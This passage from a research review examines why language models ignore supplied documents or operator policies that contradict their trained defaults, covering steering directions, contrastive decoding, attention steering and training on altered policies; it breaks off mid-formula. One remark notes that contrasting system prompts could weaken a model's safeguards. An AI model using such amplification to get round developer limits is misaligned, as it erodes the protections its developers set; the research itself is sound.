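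Conflicts between values may have more in common with each other. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) trained readouts on some pairs of values, such as honesty and helpfulness, and used them to predict which value would win in pairs left out of training. The average AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across five models. Some of the signal is evidently shared across pairs, but much of it seems specific to each pair or response.

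### A false norm about a country

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) studies cultural customs, which lie between facts and rules. A statement about a country's customs can be false, but a model has to turn it into advice about what someone should do. The paper's 9,261 scenarios cover 75 countries and draw on the Cultural Atlas, an online guide. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the guide, people there don't open gifts immediately.

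Each scenario had eight versions. One gave only the situation and a question, and six added some combination of the country, a relevant value and the true norm. The eighth named the country and stated the opposite of the true norm. The models either chose between two actions or wrote advice, which two LLM judges compared with the documented norm. The table shows how often the written advice matched that norm, and includes a further test that stated the false norm without naming the country.

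| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| False norm, no country | 28.4% | 25.7% | 44.6% |
| Country and false norm | 17.9% | 17.1% | 44.0% |

Naming the country made Llama and Gemma more likely to follow the false norm and had no effect on Qwen. It should have made the models less likely to follow the norm if they were checking it against their stored knowledge of the country. Most answers presented the false norm as a real custom of the country.

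The correct information was still available in the models. When Arif and colleagues stopped all tokens after the user's message from attending to the false norm, the share of correct advice rose from 18% to 58% in Llama and from 14% to 67% in Gemma, about the same as when the prompt never mentioned the norm. In scenarios where a model had given correct advice based on the country alone, blocking the norm restored that advice 89% of the time for Llama and 86% for Gemma. Blocking helped much less in scenarios where the model had not.

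Most of the effect came from a narrow band of layers. In Llama, blocking only layers 12 to 15 produced 73% of the effect of blocking every layer, and eight of the 128 heads in that band accounted for nearly all of the band's effect. In Gemma, the effect was spread over more heads. A related test erased the norm at successive layers and showed that all three models read true and false norms at the same depth.

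This supports the claim about computation fairly well for cultural norms. As with the false capitals, attention brings in the stated answer and displaces a remembered one that is still available. This also happens at a similar depth. In the same Llama model, Minder and colleagues switched which source the model used by replacing attention outputs in layers 12 to 16, and Zeng's probes worked best at layer 12. But each layer has 32 heads, and none of these studies checked whether its heads were the same ones the others had found. Even if the heads overlapped, researchers would need to test their role by intervention, because some heads favour memory in one prompt and context in another.

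The models here follow the text too readily, which is the opposite of ignoring a policy. If a single setting determined how much a model trusts its context, it would have to be too high for Indonesian gifts and too low for safety policies. The default about self-harm may be much stronger than the one about presents, but then the strength of the default would explain the difference, and the shared setting would explain little.

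The models' advice depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false norm. When the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, the models gave correct advice in only 5% to 8% of cases. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, the rates were 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. The source of a policy matters for a different reason, the source's authority, so a similar effect with policies wouldn't show that facts and rules share a mechanism.

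Training on correct advice for named countries gave the models more knowledge of each country, but they then resisted false norms even less. Once the training included examples that corrected a false norm, they resisted in 85% to 93% of cases.

### Whether instruction tuning weakens the use of context

Both failures could also share a cause in training. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park within a long, irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. Most of the eight open models they tested made more errors after instruction tuning. The errors largely depended on the chat template, the formatting that marks which text is the user's and which is the model's. Llama 2 13B Chat recovered 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it.

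The template shifted attention away from the user's text. Forcing some attention back to that text raised Llama's score to 93.8%, but slightly lowered its score on a reading test that involved arithmetic. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn this shift from training examples they can answer without the supplied text. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), Goyal and colleagues similarly found that training a model on answers it has already learned makes it rely more on memory.

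The models in that study are old, and the hidden-sentence test doesn't contradict anything they learned in training. Later evidence on real conflicts is mixed. Pandere and colleagues found that base models followed a one-sentence falsehood 65% to 87% of the time, compared with 22% to 37% for the instruction-tuned versions. No chat template was involved, so something else must have caused the difference. When a coherent passage made the same false claim, every version followed it at least 88% of the time. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also found that base models were generally at least as likely as tuned models to follow contradicting text. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version followed it 18.1% more, in line with what Fouilhé and colleagues found for Qwen3.

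Instruction tuning therefore reduces the use of context only in some cases. In those cases, the model may be right to reject an unsupported false claim, but that wouldn't justify ignoring an operator's rule.

One result suggests that using documents and following instructions are at least partly separate abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on tasks that depend on a supplied text. The model became more faithful to the text, but its instruction-following scores fell by 37.9%. They also fell when the comparison included only responses of similar length. This is weak evidence about shared components, however, because narrow training can damage unrelated skills.

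### From facts to rules

A signal found in one kind of factual conflict may not even carry over to another. Bae and colleagues trained probes on questions about capitals and Olympic winners to detect whether a model was using memory or the prompt, then tested them on the deprecated Python functions. Accuracy was mostly close to 50%, but reached 80.65% in the later layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Steering that model's code with the signal from the questions succeeded in 12.6% of cases. Signals found in code itself did about as badly, succeeding in 13.8% of cases on one set of problems and 8.4% on the other, so the low steering rate does not show that the signal failed to transfer.

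*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* found that when documents conflicted over dates, the conflict became detectable in early layers, while conflicts involving misinformation or faulty inference became detectable later. In five of six comparisons, steering toward context in general also gave lower accuracy than steering toward a balance between the documents.

The nearest thing to a test on rules comes from Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*. They gave four models factual questions, first alone and then after a passage with a swapped name, and subtracted the average vectors at the final token:

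$$v = \mu_{\text{question alone}} - \mu_{\text{with false passage}}$$

They then steered with this direction on other tasks without refitting it. One task supplied false documents and counted answers based on them as correct. Two others, IFEval and FollowBench, test instruction-following, mostly with rules about format, length and required content.

| Model | False documents | IFEval | FollowBench |
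|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 → 82.0 | 33.6 → 35.0 | 14.5 → 14.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0 → 79.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 15.7 → 18.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.0 → 88.0 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 16.1 → 17.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.0 → 86.0 | 25.1 → 29.4 | 14.9 → 15.9 |

Steering helped a lot with documents and only a little with rules. Many of the gains on rules are not much larger than the reported margins of about one point. But few of these rules oppose a strong default, so steering might have had little to correct even if facts and rules share a signal.

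Another of their tests sets an instruction against a strong memory. One prompt asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Steering toward the context raised the share of responses with the required ending from 30% to 53% in Llama, from 5% to 13% in Qwen and from 16% to 20% in Gemma. This is the best available evidence that a signal found in tests on facts can help a model follow an instruction it would otherwise ignore, although the model only has to copy the required word from the prompt.

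What the direction represents is also unclear. Lou and colleagues built similar directions from passages that agreed with the model or were irrelevant, and these were nearly parallel to the original, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.88 (1 means the same direction). Much of the direction may simply represent the presence of text before the question. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction's sign. The main text defines positive steering as a push toward memory, but the appendix lists cases in which positive steering made models follow the documents.

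### The experiment that would separate the explanations

No published study appears to have taken a direction found only in factual conflicts and tested it on policies that reverse a trained default. The experiment would need an open model that shows both failures, and could run as follows:

1. Find the direction using factual items only, and fix the layer and the steering strength before the model sees any policy.
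2. Apply it to short policies that reverse a default. Some should ban what the model normally allows and others should allow what it normally bans, so that a general shift toward "unsafe" can't pass for success.
3. Apply it to harmless arbitrary rules of the same length, such as one that puts every request mentioning a ball sport in category 2. Some of these should be complicated enough for the model to make mistakes.
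4. Repeat everything with a random direction of the same size, and with the policy deleted. Steering toward the context shouldn't produce the new verdict when the context contains no policy.

| Explanation | Effect on policies that reverse a default | Effect on harmless arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Memory overrides the policy through the same components as for facts | Large improvement | Little change, because no default opposes the rule |
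| The model reads or applies rules badly | Little improvement | Little improvement, and mistakes on complicated rules remain |
| The model declines rules outside the operator's authority | Little improvement where a policy crosses a limit | Little change, because the model already accepts such rules |

If the direction improved compliance with both kinds of rule equally, it would probably be strengthening attention to the prompt in general. Steering toward memory would be a further check. If memory and policy compete through these components, this steering should restore the default on policies the model normally follows but leave verdicts under the harmless rules mostly intact.

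A clear success would be strong evidence for shared components, but a failure would be harder to interpret. A default about labels could override a policy in much the same way as a remembered fact overrides a document, but through different attention heads. After a failure, researchers would have to fit a direction to the policy conflicts themselves and test whether it changes verdicts on policies not used in the fitting.

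## Run-time fixes for facts, tried on rules

If models ignore policies for the same reason that they ignore documents, a method that fixes one failure should help with the other. Several methods make a model follow documents more closely without changing its weights, by rewording the prompt, adjusting the model's predictions or redirecting its attention. Researchers have tried all three on instructions too, but most of those instructions concern format or style, and only a few go against a trained default.

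### Rewording the prompt

The easiest fix is to tell the model which source to use. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) gave six open models passages that contradicted what the models had learned. The prompt already included an instruction to answer from the passage. A stricter instruction, to follow the passage even against the model's own knowledge, raised the average score by 3.4 points on passages with swapped names and by 1.2 points on a multiple-choice test.

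Whether a model follows a rule depends on the rule's position as well as its wording. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) put the same formatting rules either in the system prompt, where operators usually have to put theirs, or at the start of the user's message. GPT-4o followed all of the rules 78% of the time in the system prompt and 84% in the user's message. Llama 3.1 8B did so 67% and 78% of the time, respectively.

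In a second test, the researchers added between 1 and 20 simple rules about what to write under certain conditions to the system prompt of an adventure game. The pass rate fell towards zero as the number of rules grew, even for the reasoning models of early 2025. The rules did not conflict with each other or with the user's messages, so stronger wording would probably not have helped much. Mu and colleagues also had models check their own replies against the system prompt and edit them, with mixed results.

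### Amplifying the effect of a document

Context-aware decoding works on the model's predictions instead. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give the example of the original LLaMA, which read a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and still answered that Argentina had won two. The document may have made "three" more likely, but not likely enough. Their method runs the model with and without the document and favours words that the document made more probable:

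$$\tilde p(y) \propto p(y \mid c, x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{a}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is the document and $y$ is a possible next word. The fraction is the number of times likelier the document made the word, and $a$ sets how much that counts. With $a = 1$, the method multiplies the probability of a word by ten if the document had already made it ten times likelier, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In terms of logits, each word's new score is

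$$(1+a)\,\text{logit}(y \mid c, x) - a\,\text{logit}(y \mid x)$$

Shi and colleagues tested this on passages with swapped names and on MemoTrap, which asks for familiar sayings with the wrong last word, such as "Better late than early". For MemoTrap, the instruction replaces the document in the formula. The table shows the share of correct answers, with $a = 1$ in both tests.

| Model | Swapped names: normal | Swapped names: with contrast | MemoTrap: normal | MemoTrap: with contrast |
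|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 14.7% | 29.0% | 28.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1% | 36.8% | 37.1% | 57.3% |
| LLaMA 13B | 11.7% | 36.7% | 23.8% | 57.1% |
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6% | 37.7% | 25.8% | 50.6% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0% | 77.1% | 82.0% | 88.7% |

The method therefore worked on facts and on an instruction from the start. But in both tests the correct answer appears word for word in the prompt, so the model only has to copy it. The gains were also much smaller in FLAN-T5, the only instruction-tuned model in the table.

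The drawback is clearer in newer models. Across the six models that Lee and colleagues tested, context-aware decoding raised the average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted what the model had learned, but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary ones. The loss follows from the formula, because a correct answer that is already likely without the passage gains little from the contrast. For example, Llama 3.1 8B normally gave a correct answer, 1960, when asked what year the US hockey team won the Olympics. With context-aware decoding, it answered "not provided", although the passage gave the date.

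### The same formula for a system prompt

To apply this to an operator's rules, researchers compare the operator's system prompt with a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". If $z_{\text{sys}}$ and $z_{\text{def}}$ are a word's logits under the two prompts, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, score it as

$$z_{\text{sys}} + a\,(z_{\text{sys}} - z_{\text{def}}) = (1+a)\,z_{\text{sys}} - a\,z_{\text{def}}$$

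This is context-aware decoding, with a default prompt replacing the input that lacks the document. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) had already contrasted edited system prompts with a default in this way in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. They adapted the method from image generators, where it is called classifier-free guidance, and wrote its strength as $\gamma$, which equals $1 + a$.

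An invented example shows when the contrast changes a decision. Suppose the logit for "safe" is 5 higher than the logit for "unsafe" when a judge reads the wine question without the alcohol rule, and 1 higher when it reads the question with the rule. The rule has moved the gap by 4, but the judge still answers "safe". With $a = 0.5$, the lead becomes

$$5 - 1.5 \times 4 = -1$$

and the verdict changes to "unsafe". In general, if the trained answer leads by $L$ without the rule and the rule shifts the gap by $s$, the new lead is $L - (1+a)s$. The contrast leaves the default as strong as it was and multiplies the effect of the rule.

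In the Bayesian picture from the first explanation, this is the same as strengthening the evidence. A policy that favoured "safe" by 9 to 1 could not overcome a prior of 49 to 1 for "unsafe". With $a = 0.8$, the same policy would count as $9^{1.8}$, or about 52 to 1, which is just enough to overcome that prior.

The method can only amplify a shift that the rule already causes. If the judge doesn't connect wine with alcohol, $s$ is 0 and the lead stays at 5 however large $a$ is. Shi and colleagues make the same point about a document that doesn't alter the prediction. A shift of 0.5 would reverse the answer only if $a$ were above 9, far beyond the strengths that these studies used. The method also amplifies the error if the judge misreads the rule. If the word "beer" makes the rule reduce the lead for a question about root beer from 5 to 2, the judge would still correctly answer "safe" at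 $a = 0.5$ but would wrongly switch to "unsafe" at $a = 1$.

Contrastive decoding should therefore help when a model interprets a rule correctly but its default behavior is too strong. It should have little effect, or even do harm, when the model misinterprets the rule. This makes it a useful test of the first two explanations as well as a possible fix.

### Results on format and style

Sanchez and colleagues gave GPT4All, an early open chatbot, system prompts that requested a tone, such as sad or enthusiastic, and asked people to compare its contrasted and ordinary replies. With $\gamma = 3$, people judged that the contrasted reply followed the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons. The two replies were about equally relevant to the user's question, but the contrasted reply became less relevant from $\gamma = 4$ upwards.

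Dong and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on the formatting rules in IFEval. With $a = 1$, strict accuracy rose by 8.5 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.1 to 2.5 points in the other four. The average gain is 3.1 points, although the paper's text gives 5.2. On one model, the contrast also made the wording of the prompt matter less. Across five phrasings of the same rules, accuracy ranged from 57% to 64% without the contrast and from 65% to 69% with it.

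The results from Mu and colleagues are less uniform. They contrasted the full prompt with one that left out the system prompt, at ten strengths. At the best strength for each test, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 67% to 77% on formatting rules, and from 63% to 79% on staying in its role after reading examples of an unrelated task. On rules for games and security tasks, such as not revealing the answer in a guessing game, it improved only from 62% to 64%. Those rules resemble a policy more closely than formatting rules do, but users in that test deliberately tried to make the model break them, so the test also measured resistance to pressure. In a version of the model that they had trained further on realistic system prompts, the contrast added less than 3 points on every test.

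One difficulty is choosing what to compare the prompt with, because removing a passage usually also means rewriting the instruction that refers to it. Lee and colleagues therefore changed one part at a time, replacing either the instruction with its opposite or the passage with an unrelated one. In the units of the wine example, reversing the instruction shifted the lead by 1.4 to 8.4, depending on the model. Replacing the passage typically shifted it about seven times as far. The instruction mattered most when the passage contradicted the model, so strengthening the instruction's effect did little harm in other cases.

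The paper's own method amplifies the effects of the instruction and the passage separately, with strengths of 1 and 0.5. It gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but took about three times as long to run as normal. On MemoTrap, where the models normally scored 66.0%, removing the whole instruction for the comparison raised the score to 69.1%, while keeping the instruction and changing only the required last word raised it to 72.0%.

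The equivalent for a safety judge would be to compare its output under the policy with its output under a copy that changes only the alcohol rule. This would separate the rule's effect from the general effect of reading a policy, which may make a judge more likely to answer "unsafe". No published study appears to have tried this.

### Redirecting attention

The previous methods amplify the effect the text already has. Attention steering is meant to increase the effect itself, by making attention heads give more weight to a passage or rule that the user has marked. It could in principle make a rule work that previously had no effect, if the model had been giving that rule too little attention.

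Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced PASTA in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*. In selected heads, it multiplies the attention on all unmarked text by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If 20% of a head's attention is on the marked text, this raises the share to about 96%. To select the heads, the researchers steer each one separately on small samples from several tasks and keep those that help on all of them.

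SpotLight (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025, *Spotlight Your Instructions*) needs no such selection. It sets a target for the share of attention that goes to the marked text, normally 10%, and intervenes only where the share falls below that. If the share is 2%, SpotLight multiplies the attention on each marked token by five, which brings the share to about 9% after rescaling. A similar method, InstABoost, multiplies attention to the instruction by a constant everywhere.

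SEKA changes the vectors that heads use to decide which tokens to attend to. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, compared these vectors, called keys, when the same text came with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one. They found directions associated with relevance and strengthened them in the keys of the marked tokens:

$$k' = k + g\,P k$$

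where $k$ is the key, $P$ picks out its component along those directions and $g$ sets the strength.

PASTA and SEKA offer the most direct comparison, because researchers tested both on knowledge conflicts and on instructions. The factual test, CounterFact, gives a model an old fact and a new one, such as that Kevin Garnett used to play basketball professionally but now plays baseball. The model passes if it gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In the instruction test, a model must replace "he" and "she" with "they" in a biography and give the person's occupation. The table shows the scores Li and colleagues report for both.

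| Model | New fact: unsteered | New fact: PASTA | New fact: SEKA | Pronouns: unsteered | Pronouns: PASTA | Pronouns: SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 93.1 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 98.0 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 76.8 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.0 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 41.3 | 67.4 | 81.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.3 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 93.9 | 68.5 | 97.7 |

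Both methods helped a great deal with facts. On pronouns, four of the five models had little room to improve, and PASTA made two of them worse. Only Gemma3-4B often failed to follow the instruction, and both methods helped it considerably. The older models in the original PASTA study had more room to improve. LLaMA-7B rose from 58.5% to 99.6% on the new facts and from 71.8% to 96.4% on pronouns, and the weaker GPT-J improved even more on both.

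The method seems to transfer better than the choice of heads. Zhang and colleagues chose heads using two instruction tasks and a biography-reading task, leaving out CounterFact, and those heads still raised LLaMA-7B's score on CounterFact's new facts to 98.8%. Transfer to instruction tasks was weaker. Heads chosen without the pronoun task brought LLaMA-7B to 83.7% on that task. Heads chosen without the task that required JSON format brought GPT-J to 46.7% on it, compared with 91.5% when the selection included that task.

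Some of the heads that help with facts also help with instructions. In LLaMA-7B, 53 heads ranked among the best 400 on all four tasks. If the rankings were unrelated, about 24 of the model's 1,024 heads would do so. But steering some heads may damage the model's output in general. Those heads would rank low on every task, which alone would make the top-400 lists overlap more than chance.

CounterFact is also an easy test to pass. When Li and colleagues steered every head with random directions instead of the learned ones, Qwen3-4B's score on the new facts still rose from 45 to 86, while its score on pronouns fell from 93 to 42. The CounterFact prompt contains both the old fact and the new one, so it isn't a pure conflict between memory and context, and the model only has to prefer the marked answer. A model can fail in many more ways when an instruction requires it to rewrite a text.

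SpotLight gave smaller but steadier gains. It raised the share of IFEval prompts on which a model followed every instruction by 5 to 11 percentage points in seven models. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, marking the relevant facts raised the share of exactly correct answers by 2 to 6 points. Mu and colleagues, however, found that a different method of increasing attention to system prompts did little to improve how well models followed them.

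Someone also has to decide what to mark. In a question-answering test, the researchers know which sentence contains the answer. In a policy with 30 rules, finding the one that applies is much of the judge's task, so marking it in advance would mean doing that part for the judge. Marking all 30 would not help the judge find the relevant one.

### Adjustable reliance on context

An operator may not want a model to follow every document as closely as possible, so some methods let the user choose how much it relies on context. JuICE and the direction that Minder and colleagues found can increase or decrease this reliance, but both require access to the model's internal states. Other methods adjust only the predictions. AdaCAD contrasts the predictions made with and without the document, and does so more strongly when they differ more. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, it gained only 3.2 points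 on contradicting passages but did no harm on ordinary ones.

CK-PLUG checks whether the document makes the model less certain of the next word. If so, it mixes the predictions made with and without the document in a proportion the user sets. CSKS trains two small models, one to follow the context and one to follow memory, and shifts a large model's predictions by a chosen multiple of the difference between the small models' predictions.

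No published study appears to have tested CK-PLUG or CSKS on policies. CK-PLUG might transfer, because a rule that cuts the lead of "safe" from 5 to 1 makes the judge less certain, as a contradicting document does. CSKS is less likely to transfer without new training, because its small models learn how to respond to context from factual conflicts.

### Too much of a good thing

All of these methods hurt performance when they are too strong. On IFEval, four of the five models that Dong and colleagues tested did worse at $a = 2$ than without any contrast. Doubling the usual strength of context-aware decoding lowered scores by 7.7 points on ordinary passages. In Sanchez and colleagues' tests, a small programming model solved 11.0% of problems normally, 11.8% at $\gamma = 1.1$ and 8.6% at $\gamma = 2$. Strong guidance also made long chains of reasoning less accurate, although more of them ended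 in a properly formatted answer.

Attention steering can have the same effect. When GPT-J had to name a person's occupation in JSON, PASTA raised the share of valid JSON from 29% to 92% but lowered the share of correct occupations from 25% to 19%. Steering more attention heads improved instruction following up to a point, then made the text less fluent. With SpotLight, an extreme attention target made the output incoherent. SpotLight also didn't improve compliance with instructions to be helpful or supportive, perhaps because compliance with these depends on the model's abilities rather than on its attention to the instruction.

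Reduced fluency doesn't matter for a safety judge that gives a one-word verdict, but the judge could start applying the rule to requests the rule doesn't cover, as in the root beer example. That problem would be more serious and harder to notice.

The methods also require access that many operators lack. Contrastive decoding needs the model's probabilities under both prompts, and attention steering needs access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a closed model usually can't use either. Contrastive decoding also at least doubles the computation.

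### Rules that go against a default

Four of the five benchmarks in Dong and colleagues' study ask models to do things that post-training discourages. In one, a system prompt restricts a chatbot to a single field, such as medicine, and tells it to refuse other questions. Some of the off-topic questions are disguised to look relevant. The restriction resembles the company policies that chatbots often broke in Choi and colleagues' tests. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

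| Comparison prompt | Answers questions in its field | Refuses off-topic questions | Refuses disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| Default, $a = 1$ | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| Default, $a = 2$ | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| "Overly helpful" assistant, $a = 3$ | 96.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |

With a default prompt for comparison, the model refused far more off-topic questions, but also more than half of the questions it should have answered. The paper's text describes the rate of these mistaken refusals as stable, but its table contradicts this. A comparison prompt describing the unwanted behaviour, an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role, worked much better because the contrast amplified the restriction rather than a general tendency to refuse.

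The improvement hardly extended to disguised questions. The formula predicts this if the model doesn't recognise a question as off-topic, because the rule then has little effect to amplify. The better comparison prompt also didn't always strengthen the restriction. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the share of permitted questions answered from 53% to 78% but lowered the share of off-topic questions refused from 66% to 53%.

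Another benchmark tests whether a model can imitate a student who is bad at maths. Without the contrast, Qwen2.5-14B still solved 91% of the problems. The contrast overcame this strong default, reducing the share solved to 32% with $a = 1$ and 11% with $a = 2$. But at $a = 2$ the model also solved fewer problems when told to imitate a good student, 76% instead of 93%, so some of the drop to 11% came from lost ability rather than from following the instruction.

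Dong and colleagues found that the best strength was generally higher for instructions that oppose the default than for formatting rules. This difference is expected if a strong prior outweighs the policy, since a larger $L$ needs a larger $a$, but not if the only problem is that the model reads the rules poorly.

Contrasting two system prompts also partly avoids making a model more obedient to everything in its context. The user's message is the same in both runs, so the contrast mainly amplifies what the operator wrote. Context-aware decoding lacks this protection, and Lee and colleagues advise operators to check passages from sources they don't control. But contrasting system prompts amplifies rules that the developer forbids as well as rules that the operator may set, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it could weaken a model's safeguards.

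None of these studies tested a judge on a policy that reverses its usual verdicts. The evidence comes from instructions about format, tone, persona and scope, and nearly all of it from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Whether contrastive decoding would change the verdict on wine depends on how far the rule moves the gap between "safe" and "unsafe". A rule might move the gap further with neutral labels such as 1 and 2. Anyone who runs an open model as a judge could measure the gap with two runs per request before trying to amplify the rule's effect.

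## Training on altered documents and altered policies

A judge that labels the wine question "safe" under every policy will get almost all ordinary training examples right, because ordinary policies allow the question. If the training data contain the question twice with opposite labels, once under an ordinary policy and once under the alcohol ban, a judge that ignores the policy can get only one of them right. When a share $q$ of the training examples go against a model's default, a model that ignores its context loses a share $q$ of the available reward. Training therefore hardly penalises ignoring the policy at $q = 0.02$, whereas at $q = 0.5$ the default is right only half the time.

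Researchers first trained models on altered documents and later on altered policies, changing the correct answer to match each alteration. Unlike the run-time fixes, this training could also teach a model to interpret rules that previously had no effect on its verdicts.

### Altered documents

Longpre and colleagues tested models on passages with swapped names and also added such passages to the training data, with the substituted name as the correct answer. The models then relied far less on memorised answers, and their accuracy on question sets from outside the training data rose by 4% to 7%.

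A model trained only in this way learns to rely on whatever it reads. DisentQA, a method from 2022, instead trains a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. If a passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, the model should give "Taiwan" as the answer from the passage and "Germany" as the answer from memory. The training that Minder and colleagues used before looking for their direction also separates the two answers, but an instruction in the prompt determines which one the model gives.

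Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. Context-DPO, from 2024, trains a model to prefer a response that follows an altered passage over one that keeps the learned answer. Reported gains in faithfulness ranged from 35% to 280%, depending on the model.

Most current models already accept a single false sentence, so they need this training less. The harder task now is making them selective, as Arif and colleagues did by adding examples that corrected a false cultural norm. An operator's policy is simpler in one respect, because a judge should follow it whatever it says, within the developer's limits.

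### Safety rules in the system prompt

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) is an early example of training on altered policies. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues trained chat models to follow a "safety config", a description in the system prompt of what the model may and may not produce. One config lets a game developer's model describe bloody fights but not severed limbs.

The CoSAlign method first uses GPT-4 to classify a prompt's risks. A program then writes configs that allow different sets of risks, so that the same prompt is acceptable under some configs and unacceptable under others. Finally, preference training on 122,000 pairs favours helpful responses that contain only permitted risks.

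To score the results, an LLM judge rates how helpful each response is, $h$, from 0 to 1. It also sets $f$ to 1 if the response keeps to the config and to −1 if it doesn't. The score is

$$\text{CoSA-Score} = \text{average of } h \times f$$

A helpful response that follows the config might add 0.8, while an equally helpful one that breaks it subtracts 0.8. A refusal adds nothing, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

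CoSAlign raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.182 to 0.408 on configs built from risks in the training data, and from 0.091 to 0.293 on configs built from three risks left out of training (weapons, drugs and sexual content). The gains were similar, at 0.23 and 0.20. The final score was lower on the unseen configs mostly because they were harder, since the model also scored lower on them before training. Training also increased the share of responses that were helpful but forbidden, from 2.9% to 8.0% on the unseen configs.

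One config, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, rules out alcohol. Asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, the CoSAlign model had the character serve juice, coffee and tea. A model given five worked examples but no CoSAlign training wrote about cold beer and wine.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a model without its safety training still followed supplied safety rules poorly. If a strong default were the only obstacle, removing it should have let the rules take effect. Following such rules therefore seems to be partly a skill a model has to learn. The result isn't conclusive, because a model that has lost its tendency to refuse may now answer everything by default.

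### Training on a single policy

Many guardrails are trained on one fixed policy, so their training doesn't reward them for reading it. Fine-tuning can teach a model a single policy, as Barreto and colleagues' hate-speech results show once the scoring is corrected, but it is less clear what happens when the policy changes.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images, on one policy at a time and tested it on five. Every test image counts as safe under the most permissive policy, L1, while a photograph of a couple embracing counts as unsafe under the strictest, L5. According to the paper's supplement, Google's Gemini generated the five policies at random, and the training didn't include them.

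After supervised fine-tuning on L1, the model called every image safe under all five policies. L1 gives every image the same label, so the model could fit the training data by always giving that answer. Training on L5 harmed performance less than the paper's text suggests. The F1 score under L5 rose from 70 to 84, accuracy under L1 fell from 47% to 41%, and the other three scores changed by less than 4 points.

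The paper's own method, SafeGuard-VL, uses reinforcement learning to reward labels that are correct under the supplied policy. The table compares the results of versions of the same base model, averaged over the five policies.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 48.7 |
| QwenGuard: supervised fine-tuning on existing guardrail data | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same data | 45.6 |
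| Reinforcement learning with edited images added | 49.4 |

Reinforcement learning hurt performance much less than supervised fine-tuning did, but even the best version barely beat the untrained model, on a test with only 62 image pairs. An image generator made the edited images by removing the harmful detail, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Such pairs teach a model which detail matters but don't require it to notice that the policy has changed.

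Supervised fine-tuning also damaged unrelated abilities. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, QwenGuard scored 12, compared with 55 for the base model and 54 after reinforcement learning. When a multiple-choice question asked how many cars were approaching, QwenGuard wrote a safety report instead of choosing an answer.

### The same image under opposite rules

PolicyShiftGuard (July 2026) keeps the image fixed and changes the policy. Song and colleagues made the training data as follows:

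1. Three vision-language models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows nudity, a real weapon or a medical setting. A majority vote settles disagreements. The models don't decide whether the image breaks a policy.
2. A program applies each policy to those facts. A medical policy might allow nudity in an educational setting, for example, while a family policy blocks all nudity.
3. Each prompt combines seven policies, one for each kind of risk. The image is unsafe if any of the seven blocks it.

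This separation makes the labels easy to check, because if a label changes while the image stays the same, the rules must have changed.

In the first stage of training, the model learned to give verdicts on 3,000 examples. The researchers shuffled the order and names of the policies so that the model couldn't learn, say, that the third policy always concerns drugs. This training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 from 65.7 to 72.9, but it made the model worse at changing its verdicts correctly under unfamiliar policies.

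The second stage therefore uses matched prompts with the same image, one under policies that permit it and one under policies that block it. Let $s^+$ be the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policies and $s^-$ its score under the permitting ones. The training adds the penalty

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - (s^+ - s^-)\bigr)$$

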